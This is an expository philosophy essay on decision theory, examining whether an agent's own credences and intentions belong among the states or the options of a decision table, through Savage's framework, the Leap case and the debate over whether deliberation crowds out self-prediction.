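# Are an agent's own beliefs and intentions part of the state of the world or among the agent's options?

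## The question and the decision table

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. Its standard models separate what the agent can do from what she cannot affect. The agent's own beliefs, intentions and decisions are hard to place in this division, because they are facts about the world that a psychologist could record, yet they seem at least partly up to her. Someone wondering whether to take a job in another city, for example, may notice that she already half intends to go. She can treat that intention as a fact to take into account or as something she is free to drop. Theorists disagree about which treatment is right, and the disagreement matters in practice because moving an attitude from one side of the model to the other can reverse the resulting advice.

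### Acts, states and outcomes

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* divides a decision problem into three parts. Acts are the options the agent chooses between. Outcomes are the possible results, described in enough detail to include everything she cares about. States are the outside circumstances that determine which outcome each act would lead to. The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes states as conditions "out of my control" that still matter for what to do. In her example, someone is considering living on a boat, and the state is whether the boat is seaworthy.

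Another person's decision can be a state. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two arrested partners must each confess or keep silent without knowing what the other does, and the columns of each prisoner's table are the other's possible choices. So the model can accommodate other people's minds, but it runs into difficulty with the agent's own.

Two sets of numbers complete the decision table. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a utility measures how much the agent wants or dreads an outcome. In the textbook's example, a person has found a mushroom and is fairly confident it is a tasty paddy straw and not a lethal death cap.

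| | Paddy straw (credence 0.8) | Death cap (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied (+1) | dead (−100) |
| Don't eat | hungry (−1) | hungry (−1) |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities across the columns, weighted by the credences:

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

Here Cr(S₁) is the credence in the first state and U(O₁) is the utility of the act's outcome in that state. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and leaving it has an expected utility of −1. On this model, a rational agent takes the act with the highest expected utility, so she goes hungry even though the mushroom is probably fine. This is what she should do given what she believes and wants. If the mushroom is in fact a paddy straw, she has missed a good meal but has not chosen badly.

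Credences appear only at the heads of the columns. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes explicit, the classical theory uses the agent's beliefs about states but not her beliefs about her acts. The table has no cell for her credence that she will eat the mushroom (her act probability, for short) or for her intention to eat it, if she has one.

### When the state depends on the act

Not every set of columns is suitable. In the same textbook, a student deciding whether to study for an exam draws up a table with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass". In either column she is better off not studying, because she has more fun. One act dominates another when it does better in every state, so she concludes that not studying dominates and goes out for the evening. Her mistake is to overlook that studying affects which column she will end up in.

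Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the theory its standard form, ruled such tables out. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, note that the ban is not explicit in his formalism, but that his theory yields absurdities without it. In their example, a cook divides the possible states into "eat heartily" and "go hungry", observes that gas costs money in both, and so never turns on the oven. Requiring that the probabilities of the states not depend on the agent's act blocks this reasoning.

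If a table breaks the requirement, one remedy is to let the weights differ from row to row. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The textbook puts her utilities at 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. Studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

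But "depend" has two meanings here, and decision theorists disagree about which one to use. Under evidential decision theory, the agent weighs each outcome by its probability given that she takes the option, so an option ranks higher the better the news would be that she had taken it. Under causal decision theory, she counts only what an option would bring about, not what it merely indicates. She therefore gives any circumstance she cannot influence the same weight in every row.

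Both theories give the student the same advice, because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it. They disagree when an act is only a sign of an outcome. In the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a single gene produces both the disease and the taste for cigarettes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works out what a person who believed this should do. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and her credence in cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. Evidential decision theory gives smoking a score of −7 and abstaining −2, so she should abstain. Causal decision theory uses her overall credence in cancer, p, for both acts, because she already has the gene or lacks it. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10p and abstaining −10p, so smoking is better by 1 whatever p is.

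Another remedy keeps the weights and redefines the columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits David Lewis with a version in which each state is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. For the student, one state would be "I pass if I study and fail if I don't", and another would be "I pass regardless". Studying has no influence over which hypothesis is true, so the requirement holds again, and the causal facts that made her first table fail are now part of the states.

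### Attitudes and direction of fit

An attitude is a mental state directed at a possible fact or course of action. Examples are believing that the train is late, wanting it to be on time, intending to catch it and deciding to walk instead. Attitudes differ in what is wrong when they don't match the world, and philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words on them. If both say butter but the basket has margarine in it, the detective has made a mistake in his record, while the shopper's list is fine and his mistake is in what he did. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Anscombe (1998), describes the difference by how each man would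 correct his mistake, the detective by changing his list and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's record because it ought to match the world. Desires and intentions are like the shopping list because the world ought to match them.

Some philosophers treat this as a claim about psychology. Konek and Levinstein quote Michael Smith's version, in which a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, whereas a desire tends to last and to lead her to satisfy it. They prefer to read direction of fit as a claim about what makes an attitude or an action good. They imagine that God's belief that there is light causes the light. Once the light is there, the belief is good as a belief only because it is accurate, and having caused the light doesn't make it any better.

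Direction of fit does not fully settle where attitudes belong in the table. It suggests putting beliefs with the states, since they are meant to match how things are, and intentions with the acts. But "I am going to leap" can be a forecast or the expression of an intention, and the words alone don't determine which. Anscombe's test is whether it makes sense to ask the speaker "why?" in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. A person can also discover in herself an intention she formed last week and plan around it, as she would plan around a bad knee. And some beliefs, like God's in the example, help to bring about the fact they are about.

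### Bob at the chasm

Bob stands at the edge of a chasm and may try to leap it. Confidence steadies him so much that his chance of success exactly equals c, his credence that he would succeed. If he jumps with c = 0.3, he has a 30% chance of getting across, and with c = 0.9 he has a 90% chance. The philosopher Hilary Greaves devised this case, called "Leap", to ask what credence Bob should have if only accuracy counts. The idea that confidence can help a jump succeed is much older. In a passage reprinted as *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, William James imagines a climber in the Alps whose only escape is a terrible leap. Hope gives the climber the nerve to make it, while mistrust keeps him hesitating until he is exhausted and trembling.

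Adding payoffs turns Greaves's question about belief into a question about what to do. Suppose a successful leap is worth +10, a fall −40, and staying put 0.

Suppose we treat c as a fixed fact about Bob, like the width of the chasm. The expected value of leaping is then 10c − 40(1 − c), or 50c − 40, which is above zero only when c exceeds 0.8. Bob should therefore stay where he is if his credence is 0.7, since leaping would have an expected loss of 5, and leap if it is 0.9, since he could then expect to gain 5.

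Suppose instead that c is among the things Bob chooses. His options are now pairs, a credence together with a leap or a stay, and the best pair is c = 1 and leap, worth 10. The Bob who sat at 0.7 and was right to stay put is now wrong to, because he could have talked himself into certainty and jumped. Nothing about the chasm, the payoffs or the effect of confidence has changed. (Whether anyone can pick a credence like this is a separate matter. Konek and Levinstein distinguish coming to have a credence, which has effects like any other event, from having it, and the plan "choose c = 1" trades on the effects.)

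A third way to treat c, which looks like the most orthodox, is to use it only as a weight. Credences were used this way in the mushroom table, where they appeared neither among the acts nor as part of any state. Bob's table would have a column for "I would make it" and a column for "I would fall", and he would need a number to write above the first. The mushroom hunter's 0.8 was an estimate of something already settled, since the mushroom was of one species or the other before she thought about it. Bob has no settled fact to estimate. If he writes 0.2, his chance is 0.2 and he should stay; if he writes 0.95, his chance is 0.95 and leaping is worth 7.5. Either number is correct once he holds it, so no evidence about the chasm could favour one over the other. He cannot fill in the table, because adopting a weight changes the chance it is supposed to estimate.

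Oddly, Bob's table does not break the independence requirement as it stands. The acts are leaping and staying, and whether Bob actually leaps makes no difference to whether he would make it if he did. The columns depend on his credence, but the requirement covers only acts.

Lewis's remedy can be extended to this case. Let the state be a threshold t, the confidence this jump requires, and let Bob succeed whenever his confidence c is at least t. If t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it is at or below c is c, so the new description gives Bob the same chances as the old one. But t depends on the rock, the wind and the build of Bob's legs, not on what he thinks.

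| | t up to 0.5 (probability 0.5) | t from 0.5 to 0.9 (probability 0.4) | t above 0.9 (probability 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap with c = 0.5 | +10 | −40 | −40 | −15 |
| Leap with c = 0.9 | +10 | +10 | −40 | +5 |
| Leap with c = 1 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every cell now has a definite entry that doesn't depend on the weights, because the repair separates two parts of Bob's beliefs. His credence over t still weights the columns, while his confidence in the jump is now in the rows.

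In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) point out that Savage's method of inferring an agent's beliefs from her choices requires the state to stay the same from one choice to the next. The threshold also meets this condition, but "Bob would make it" does not, since it can be true in the morning and false after an afternoon of worry. They also identify a problem with the method, which requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Once the states cover all possible causal relationships, nearly all of those assignments are acts that nobody could perform. With three available acts and three outcomes, there are 27 ways for outcomes to depend on acts, hence 27 states and about 7.6 trillion assignments of outcomes to them.

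The threshold doesn't determine which rows Bob has. If his confidence is stuck at 0.5, he has only the first and last rows, and he should stay. If he can choose his confidence, he has all four, and leaping with c = 1 beats the others without any need for probabilities, because it does at least as well in every column and better in some. The columns and their weights are the same in both cases, so we have to specify separately whether c is given or chosen.

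The possible answers differ in where they place an attitude in the model. It may stay outside the table, as a weight or valuation that the modeller applies; Savage's theory treats beliefs and desires this way. It may be part of the state, so that a full description of the world includes what Bob believes and intends as well as the width of the chasm. Or it may be among the options, as something Bob settles by choosing. The answer need not be the same for every attitude. For example, someone could hold that Bob's confidence is a fact he can't change, while his decision to jump is up to him.

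## The view that acts and attitudes stay out of the state

In Savage's own theory, the table includes nothing that the agent believes, wants or intends. It would leave out Bob's confidence and his half-formed intention to jump. A theorist looks at Bob's choices and only then attributes to him the beliefs and desires that would make sense of them.

### Reading beliefs and desires off choices

Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, describes how Savage starts from a set of states and a set of outcomes. Any set of states is an event, and an act is a function that pairs every state with an outcome. Eating the mushroom, for instance, is the function that pairs "paddy straw" with being satisfied and "death cap" with being dead. Two courses of action that lead to the same outcomes in the same states are therefore the same act.

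Preferences between acts are the only psychological input, and Savage keeps them close to behaviour. Loosely, a person prefers one act to another if she would decide on it when she had to choose and nothing else was available. To see how choices like this could disclose a belief, suppose someone may have a prize if it rains tomorrow or the same prize if it stays dry. If she picks the rain prize, she presumably thinks rain the likelier of the two. Savage lists conditions on preferences and proves that anyone who meets them fits this description, where f and g are any two acts:

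she weakly prefers f to g exactly when Σ Cr(Eᵢ) × U(f(Eᵢ)) ≥ Σ Cr(Eᵢ) × U(g(Eᵢ))

(The events Eᵢ divide up the states finely enough that each act has a single outcome within each event.) Only one probability function Cr fits the agent's preferences, and only one utility function U, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Decision theorists call such a result a representation theorem. Elliott stresses that the uniqueness depends on assuming that the agent maximises expected utility and that her credences obey the laws of probability. Other rules of choice could fit the same preferences with other numbers.

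Savage's mathematics doesn't settle whether her belief is nothing more than this pattern of preference or whether the pattern is only evidence of it. Elliott uses "preference functionalism" for the family of views on which preferences largely determine a person's credences, and he thinks someone can hold such a view without being a behaviourist.

Cr assigns numbers only to events. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to spend Saturday hiking or gardening. Every state is compatible with her doing either, so no set of states contains exactly the cases in which she hikes, and "Ann hikes" gets no credence. The same is true of any proposition that depends on what she does. Elliott's example is the proposition that he will eat dinner tomorrow, which gets no credence even though he is very confident of it.

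Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reads Savage's division into acts, states and consequences as a rule about which propositions get which numbers in a given problem, not as a metaphysical doctrine that choices are not part of the world. States get probabilities and no utilities, consequences get utilities and no probabilities, and acts get only the expected utilities the theory calculates for them. The same proposition can be an act in one problem and a state in another. "Ann hikes" is an act for Ann on Saturday morning and a state for a friend deciding whether to pack two lunches.

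So leaving out an agent's credences about her own choice may be just a modeling convention, but a number of philosophers think she has no such credences while she deliberates. Levi's slogan for this is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions. The weak thesis is that someone choosing among options doesn't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she doesn't give them any probabilities at all. Most of the dispute is about the strong thesis, whose best-known defenders are Levi and Wolfgang Spohn.

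### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn's argument in a 1977 paper on Savage's model starts from the old idea that we can measure how confident someone is by the bets she will take. If Ann will pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.2. This is her betting rate, the ratio of price to prize.

Now suppose someone offers her a bet on what she will do on Saturday. Hiking is worth 10 units of utility to her and gardening 8. The bet costs 1 and pays 5 if she gardens. If she takes it, gardening becomes worth 8 + 5 − 1 = 12 and hiking 10 − 1 = 9. Hiking without the bet is still worth 10, so she should take the bet and garden. Her earlier opinion about what she would do makes no difference. If she had put the chance of gardening at 0.05, then by the usual calculation the bet would have an expected value of 0.05 × 5 − 1 = −0.75 and she should decline it.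 But she should still accept, because she can make sure of winning by gardening.

Changing the size of the bet shows that the odds have dropped out altogether.

| Bet on gardening | Price ÷ prize | Garden with the bet | Hike with the bet | Hike without it | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, pays 5 | 0.20 | 12 | 9 | 10 | Take it and garden |
| Costs 0.40, pays 2 | 0.20 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10 | Refuse it and hike |
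| Costs 8, pays 11 | 0.73 | 11 | 2 | 10 | Take it and garden |

She accepts one bet at a rate of 0.20 and refuses another at the same rate, and she accepts a bet on much worse terms than the one she refuses. Her choices depend on the net gain, which is the prize minus the price. She takes any bet on gardening that would net her more than 2, which is exactly the difference in utility between hiking and gardening. The procedure has therefore measured her utilities and provided no information about her credence.

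Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s first developed a systematic way to measure belief through choices, seems to have anticipated this. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) compare his method to a bank of switches. The agent sets each switch on or off, accepting or declining a gamble, and the pattern of settings reveals her credences. A gamble on how she will set a switch only attaches a reward to that setting. Ramsey wrote that a proposed action is "something it is within our power to make true or false", and so is not an intellectual problem for the person deciding. He allowed that one can treat a later voluntary action as an intellectual problem ("Shall I be able to keep it up?"), but only by dissociating oneself from one's future self.

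Rabinowicz finds an unstated premise in Spohn's reasoning. Ann should take the bet only if she is sure that she will garden once she has taken it. Betting on an action isn't the same as deciding to do it, so if she thinks she might take the bet and then walk up a hill instead, she may be wise to decline. To be sure that she will garden, she must be sure that she will act rationally. But if she is sure of that and can work out which act is rational, she is also sure which act she will do, which the weak thesis rules out. The argument for the strong thesis would therefore rest on denying the weak one.

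He then repairs the argument by assuming only that Ann thinks she would probably garden if she took the bet. Offering her the bet then raises her credence that she will garden, which makes the bet useless for measuring that credence. But this version also applies to next month's Saturday, since a bet placed now on gardening then would give her a reason to garden. Most defenders of the thesis, including Levi, want to keep credences about one's future choices. Rabinowicz considers letting Ann forget the bet as soon as she has made it, so that it can't influence her later. That preserves credences about next month's choice but doesn't help with this morning's, because she settles the bet and the choice together and has no time to forget.

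So he grants that Ann has no betting rate for her present options, but denies that she therefore has no credence about them. Credence is strength of belief. Betting is one way of acting on it, and fails as a measure when the bet interferes with what it is meant to measure. Similarly, a thermometer that heats the water is a bad thermometer, but the water still has a temperature. This seems right to me, and I think both camps can accept it.

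Rabinowicz even describes a betting arrangement that would not interfere with the bettor's choice. Ann commits herself to a bet at a stated price without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Suppose her credence that she will garden is 0.3 and the bet pays 10 if she does. At a price of 4, buying has an expected value of 3 − 4 = −1 and selling has +1. At a price of 2, the signs reverse. She expects no loss on either side only if the price is 3, so if she judges such commitments by their worst expectation, the price she accepts reveals her credence. Since she doesn't know which side she will be on, the commitment gives her no new reason to garden or to hike. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never this uncertain about which side they would get, and that Ann should refuse the commitment under Levi's own rule for choice under uncertainty. The example establishes only that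 some disposition to bet could in principle reveal a credence in one's present option.

### A credence with nothing to do

Spohn also had a simpler argument, which he has told Rabinowicz is the one that makes the thesis so intuitive. Ann compares 10 for hiking with 8 for the alternative and goes hiking. If she is also 90% confident that she will hike, that probability is not part of either figure. She chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is, so there is no point in saying that she has probabilities for her own acts.

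Even opponents of the thesis accept the premise. James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory who replied to Levi in 2002, calls it absurd for an agent's view of whether an act is advisable to depend on how likely she thinks she is to do it. He holds that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. In his account, an agent's beliefs about her own acts help explain how she reaches a decision but do not help justify it.

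Elliott questions the conclusion, pointing out that in Savage's theory utilities for events don't guide choice either. Ann can't affect the weather, so how much she would like a dry Saturday, as such, doesn't bear on what she should do, yet nobody infers that she has no preference about the weather. Elliott also tends to choose caffeinated drinks over decaffeinated ones, knows this about himself, and sees no reason to stop being confident of it while he is choosing.

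Rabinowicz also asks why Ann would discard her credence that she will hike. She had good evidence for it last night, she has the same evidence this morning, and starting to deliberate does nothing to undermine it. If the credence does no harm, she may as well keep it, and he thinks it can be useful. Someone who finds an option both unattractive and very unlikely can reasonably spend less time thinking about it. Also, as she leans toward one act or another, her credences about what she will do may shift and change which act looks better. This would explain why some decisions are so hard to settle. Spohn replies, in correspondence that Rabinowicz quotes, that these uses belong to a theory of the process of deliberating, which decision theory was never meant to be.

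That response seems fair, but it weakens the strong thesis. If decision theory evaluates acts and doesn't describe what goes on in Ann's head, then we can't tell whether she has a probability for an act from the fact that the evaluation doesn't use one. The argument gives Savage a good reason to leave act probabilities out of his table, but no reason to think Ann lacks them.

### What an agent is sure she won't do

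Levi's main argument is that assigning probabilities to one's own acts would cause problems. Someone offers Ann a bet that pays 5 if she hikes. At a price of 4, hiking with the bet is worth 11, more than hiking without it. At 4.99 hiking with the bet is still slightly better, and at 5 she loses nothing by accepting. So she will pay up to the full prize, and her betting rate for hiking is 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will hike.

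Levi also holds that an act is available to an agent only if it is compatible with everything she fully believes. Once Ann is certain that she won't garden, her only option is to hike, even if she still thinks gardening is in her power. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so the acts available to a rational agent would always be the acts that rationality permits. The instruction to choose the best option would then never exclude anything, which Levi calls "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". To avoid this result, he denies that an agent has credences for her options.

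Rabinowicz objects that what Ann will pay for a package of the bet and the hike doesn't tell us what she would pay for the bet alone, even if she will pay 5 for the package. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate but not to accelerate without swerving. Levi answers that the packages are the options. If Ann can choose "take the bet and hike", she must be sure that choosing it would bring it about, so she can't doubt that she would follow through. If we consider the bet alone, we are considering someone who isn't deciding whether to hike, and nobody denies that such a person can have a credence about whether she will hike.

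A harder case for Levi is a tie, also from Rabinowicz. Suppose hiking and gardening are both worth 10. By the reasoning above, Ann would pay the full 5 for a bet on hiking and then hike, and she would just as willingly pay the full 5 for a bet on gardening and then garden. Both betting rates are then 1, but no coherent person is certain of each of two things that exclude each other. Levi replies that no rational agent would pay full price for both bets, and that in a tie only the bet on "one or the other" has a settled rate. Ann would indeed not buy both at once, since she would be sure to lose one of them. But the original rate of 1 was calculated for a single bet, and the same calculation applies to each bet offered alone. The tie looks to me like evidence that this procedure never measured credence.

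In his 2007 paper, Levi explicitly makes the argument depend on identifying credences with betting rates. He writes that an agent may have act probabilities provided they don't help determine the expected values of her options, in which case they are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He doesn't claim that having them is incoherent. He and Rabinowicz therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both hold that betting rates can't reveal what a deliberating agent expects herself to do, but they differ over whether a belief that can't help determine her options' expected values is worth having.

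In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek disputes other steps in the argument. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, because her evidence about herself rarely rules out a lapse. Even if she is certain that she will pick the best option, she may not yet know which one it is. Ann may have to think for an hour about the forecast and the state of her knees, and during that hour both acts are serious possibilities for her. If an ideally rational agent would see the answer at once, then she doesn't deliberate, and a better slogan would be "rationality crowds out deliberation".

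Hájek also disputes what Levi means by "available". In the ordinary sense, an option is something a person can do, and someone who is certain that she will order the red wine can still order the white. Rabinowicz mentions a similar but less contentious condition, on which an act stops being an option if the agent believes both that she won't do it and that she wouldn't do it even if she seriously considered it. In that case, thinking about the act would be pointless. But if she expects not to do it only because she doesn't expect to consider it, it would still be an option.

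The dispute affects where attitudes go in the model. If Levi is right, a firm enough belief about one's own act removes a row from the table. The list of options would then depend on the agent's opinions, and we could not draw up Ann's table from facts about the weather and her legs alone.

### The cost of the gaps

If Ann has no credence about hiking, she also lacks credences about a great deal else. Suppose she has credences for some event E given that she does A and given that she doesn't, and that they differ. If she had an overall credence in E as well, the laws of probability would fix a credence for A:

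P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] ÷ [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)]

The student with the exam was 90% confident of passing if she studied and 20% if she didn't. If she is 55% confident of passing overall, her credence that she will study must be (0.55 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5. So the strong thesis implies that while she is deciding whether to study, she can't have any overall credence that she will pass. Spohn and Levi both accept this consequence.

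Levi also concludes that the thesis undermines causal decision theory wherever that theory disagrees with its rivals. In the smoking case, causal decision theory used an overall credence in cancer, p. Combined with the figures of 0.8 and 0.2, p would fix the agent's credence that she will smoke, which the thesis rules out. But the verdict in that case was the same for every p, so an agent without any particular p could still reach it. The objection applies only where the causal verdict varies with p. Evidential decision theory needs only the credences conditional on each act. Rabinowicz and Levi agree that a suitably weakened form of it survives the thesis, although Richard Jeffrey's original version, which assigns credences to acts as it does to everything else, does not.

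Hájek gives everyday examples of these gaps. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, he may have no opinion about how likely she is to worry. If he has a twin who always chooses as he does, he may have no credence about the twin's choice either. Or he may know a great deal about an agent's situation, form sensible credences about what the agent will do, and then learn that he is the agent. Those credences are then supposed to vanish. He also thinks it obvious that a diner who is still choosing can judge that she is likelier to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and likelier to have either than a shot of petrol.

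His more technical complaint is about how credences change. Under conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule, a person who learns E should set her new credence in anything to her old credence in it given E. According to the thesis, a diner has a credence about her dinner in the afternoon, loses it at seven when she starts to think about the menu, and regains it once she has ordered. Nothing she learned at seven explains the loss.

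Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are commonplace. (Hájek calls the thesis DARC, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) Their example is Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, learned something important over lunch and is now thinking it through. A constable who reports that she is 75% confident misunderstands her situation, because she is between opinions, like an airport arrivals board while its flaps are spinning. Any creature that takes time to update will have periods like this, and they think a formal rule that has no room for them shouldn't be read literally.

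The comparison shows that a gap during updating need not be a problem. As Liu and Price acknowledge, it doesn't show that deliberation must produce one. A board could have a second screen that stays lit while the flaps turn, and Marple could keep her old 75% on file, marked as under review. Whether that number counts as a credence depends partly on how we use the word. To be more than a claim about thinkers who update slowly, the thesis needs to identify something specific to an agent's own choices.

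### Knowing an intention by making up one's mind

Liu and Price appeal to the way people ordinarily know their own minds. Someone asked whether she believes it is raining looks out of the window rather than examining herself, and in settling whether it is raining she settles what she believes. To say what she believed yesterday, or what her brother believes, she has to consult evidence about a person. Philosophers call this feature of present-tense self-knowledge transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to the question about the weather. Liu and Price take their account of it from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge (2001).

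Moran extends the point to action. A person normally answers the question "What am I going to do now?" by considering what there is reason to do. Once she has answered it, she knows what she will do and can tell others, but she came to know it by deciding. Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the landlady asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow, which are plainly different questions. After a week of his wrong forecasts, she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order toast today. The second question is odd because, for someone still deciding whether to have toast, it is the same as the first.

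This explains the asymmetry that puzzled Hájek. He had argued that a deliberating agent has more evidence about her choice than any onlooker does, including her first faint inclination towards the red wine, so it would be strange if the onlooker could have a credence about that choice and she could not. On Liu and Price's account, her special source of knowledge is the decision itself. While she uses that source, she can't also treat her choice as an open question about a person whose habits she has studied.

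It also shows that little of the disagreement with Joyce is substantive. Joyce models deliberation as a series of steps and treats a partly formed intention as a partial belief about what one will do. Liu and Price note that Ramsey would have classified the same thing as an intention. Joyce agrees with Levi that the agent shouldn't reason from how likely she is to act to whether she should. He also holds that a rational agent is entitled to ignore, while deliberating, any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. He calls this the Evidential Autonomy Thesis, which Liu and Price regard as another name for the thesis about deliberation and prediction.

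The version they finally defend is much narrower than the strong thesis. It allows credences that come from tentative deciding, and records of earlier credences. It excludes only a credence about one's present act that rests on evidence about oneself and has its usual effects during deliberation. They admit that this does not answer Hájek's remark that a person can have a credence without attending to it. Price has separately suggested that such credences may exist in a muted form, disengaged from the decision. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat from the thesis, though he wonders what is left of a credence that has lost its usual effects.

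Ignoring evidence about oneself can be a mistake, however. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses a case from Berislav Marušić (2015), in which a woman is thinking of training for a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. In a companion case, her willpower is excellent, but she can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, which she has a 30% chance of doing. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but Vavova thinks the woman should not treat them alike, because sticking to the training is up to her and winning the lottery is not. Deliberation therefore "complicates" prediction, but Vavova thinks the woman should still take the 30% into account. A lifelong smoker who disregards how often people fail to quit is likely to try it in the worst way, all at once and with no help.

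Vavova leaves open how to put this into numbers, and the example is less of a test for Levi than it seems, because training for a marathon takes months of separate decisions. Levi allows an agent to predict all of them except the one she is making now, so the columns of her decision table this morning may include "I keep it up" and "I give up in March". The evidence about her willpower bears on those columns, because it is evidence about what she will do later. Savage's layout excludes only whether she signs up today from the columns.

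### What the theorems can establish

The dispute has practical consequences for anyone who wants to derive credences from preferences. Elliott examines a well-known argument for probabilism, the doctrine that rational credences obey the laws of probability. Its first premise is that ideally rational people meet Savage's conditions on preference. By Savage's theorem, anyone who meets those conditions can be represented as having credences that obey the laws of probability. The final premise is that anyone who can be represented this way actually has those credences.

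Elliott shows that this needs another premise, which its defenders rarely state: Savage's events must include every proposition about which the agent has a credence. Suppose Ann's credences about the weather are coherent, but she is 0.7 confident that she will hike and 0.6 confident that she won't. These last two credences are incoherent together, and Savage's theorem doesn't rule them out, because "Ann hikes" isn't an event. One could extend the probability function to cover her acts. But her preferences don't constrain the extension in any interesting way, and incoherent extensions fit them as well as coherent ones.

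If deliberation crowds out prediction, the gap is harmless, since it contains no credences that could cause problems. Some defenders of the thesis count this as an advantage of Savage's approach. Elliott thinks the advantage is not worth it, because the thesis conflicts with conditionalization, so they would be securing one half of Bayesian orthodoxy by giving up the other. Liu and Price's reply about gaps reduces the conflict, but only by loosening the rule of conditionalization.

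A different theorem of the same type would not help either, because the problem arises wherever acts are functions from states to outcomes and at least one state is compatible both with doing an act and with not doing it. Any useful decision table meets that condition. If a column already settled that Ann hikes, the row for gardening would have no outcome in that column, and the two acts could not be compared there. So the feature that lets the table compare acts also prevents it from representing her opinion about which one she will choose. Elliott concludes that preferences over acts can give at best part of an account of credence, and that the rest must come from elsewhere, for instance from how credences respond to evidence. He adds that Jeffrey's theory, which does include acts, starts from what a person would like to be true, which is harder to observe than what she picks.

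### Open alternatives without ignorance

Levi feared that prediction would eliminate an agent's options. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, agrees that an agent must have more than one option but denies that prediction threatens this. List defines free will as the combination of being an agent with goals and beliefs, having alternative courses of action to choose from, and controlling one's actions through one's own mental states. The paper concentrates on the alternatives.

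Decision theory distinguishes what an agent can do from what it would be rational for her to do. If only one course of action were ever possible, advice would be either trivial, because she had no alternative, or pointless, because it recommended something she could not do. List argues that the descriptive side of the theory would suffer as well. Economists record a person's choices as a function from menus to selections. For example, she takes the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, and the banana when offered only the banana and the coconut. If the unchosen fruits were never possible for her, the second choice would have to mean something like "when she falsely thinks she could have the banana or the coconut, only the banana is possible". Menus would then describe her mistaken beliefs about what she could choose, and an observer could no longer establish what was on the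 menu by setting out the fruit. This would be especially awkward for Savage's approach, which starts from choices because they are observable.

Itzhak Gilboa has argued that free will is an illusion, partly because people can often foresee what they will do, but that rational choice requires this illusion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed understanding freedom as a strong kind of unpredictability. List answers both with an example. He doesn't drink alcohol, and anyone who knows him can predict what he will order in a bar, but he could still order a whisky. Someone who predicts his order relies on his preferences and treats the whisky as something he has reason not to choose. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse, by contrast, implies that nothing else can happen under the laws of nature.

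If List is right, Savage's separation of acts from states doesn't depend on the strong thesis. Ann's hike stays out of the columns because it is up to her, and it is still up to her even if she knows that she will go.

List goes further and infers that people have free will, since our best explanations of behaviour assume it and scientists generally believe in what their best explanations require. This inference is less secure. In List's decision trees, a continuation is possible at a given point if it is one of the paths that branch off there. Someone who thinks that physics fixes every choice in advance could draw the same tree and read its branches as the things Ann would do if she preferred them. List rejects such conditional readings at the outset for weakening the idea of free will, and argues that facts about physics don't settle what is possible for an agent described in terms of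 beliefs and goals. Spohn, in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, connects decision theory and free will more cautiously. He takes decision theory to be about how people should act and free will to be about what actually determines their actions, and he links them on the grounds that people do, roughly, act as they should.

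## The view that acts and attitudes are facts like any others

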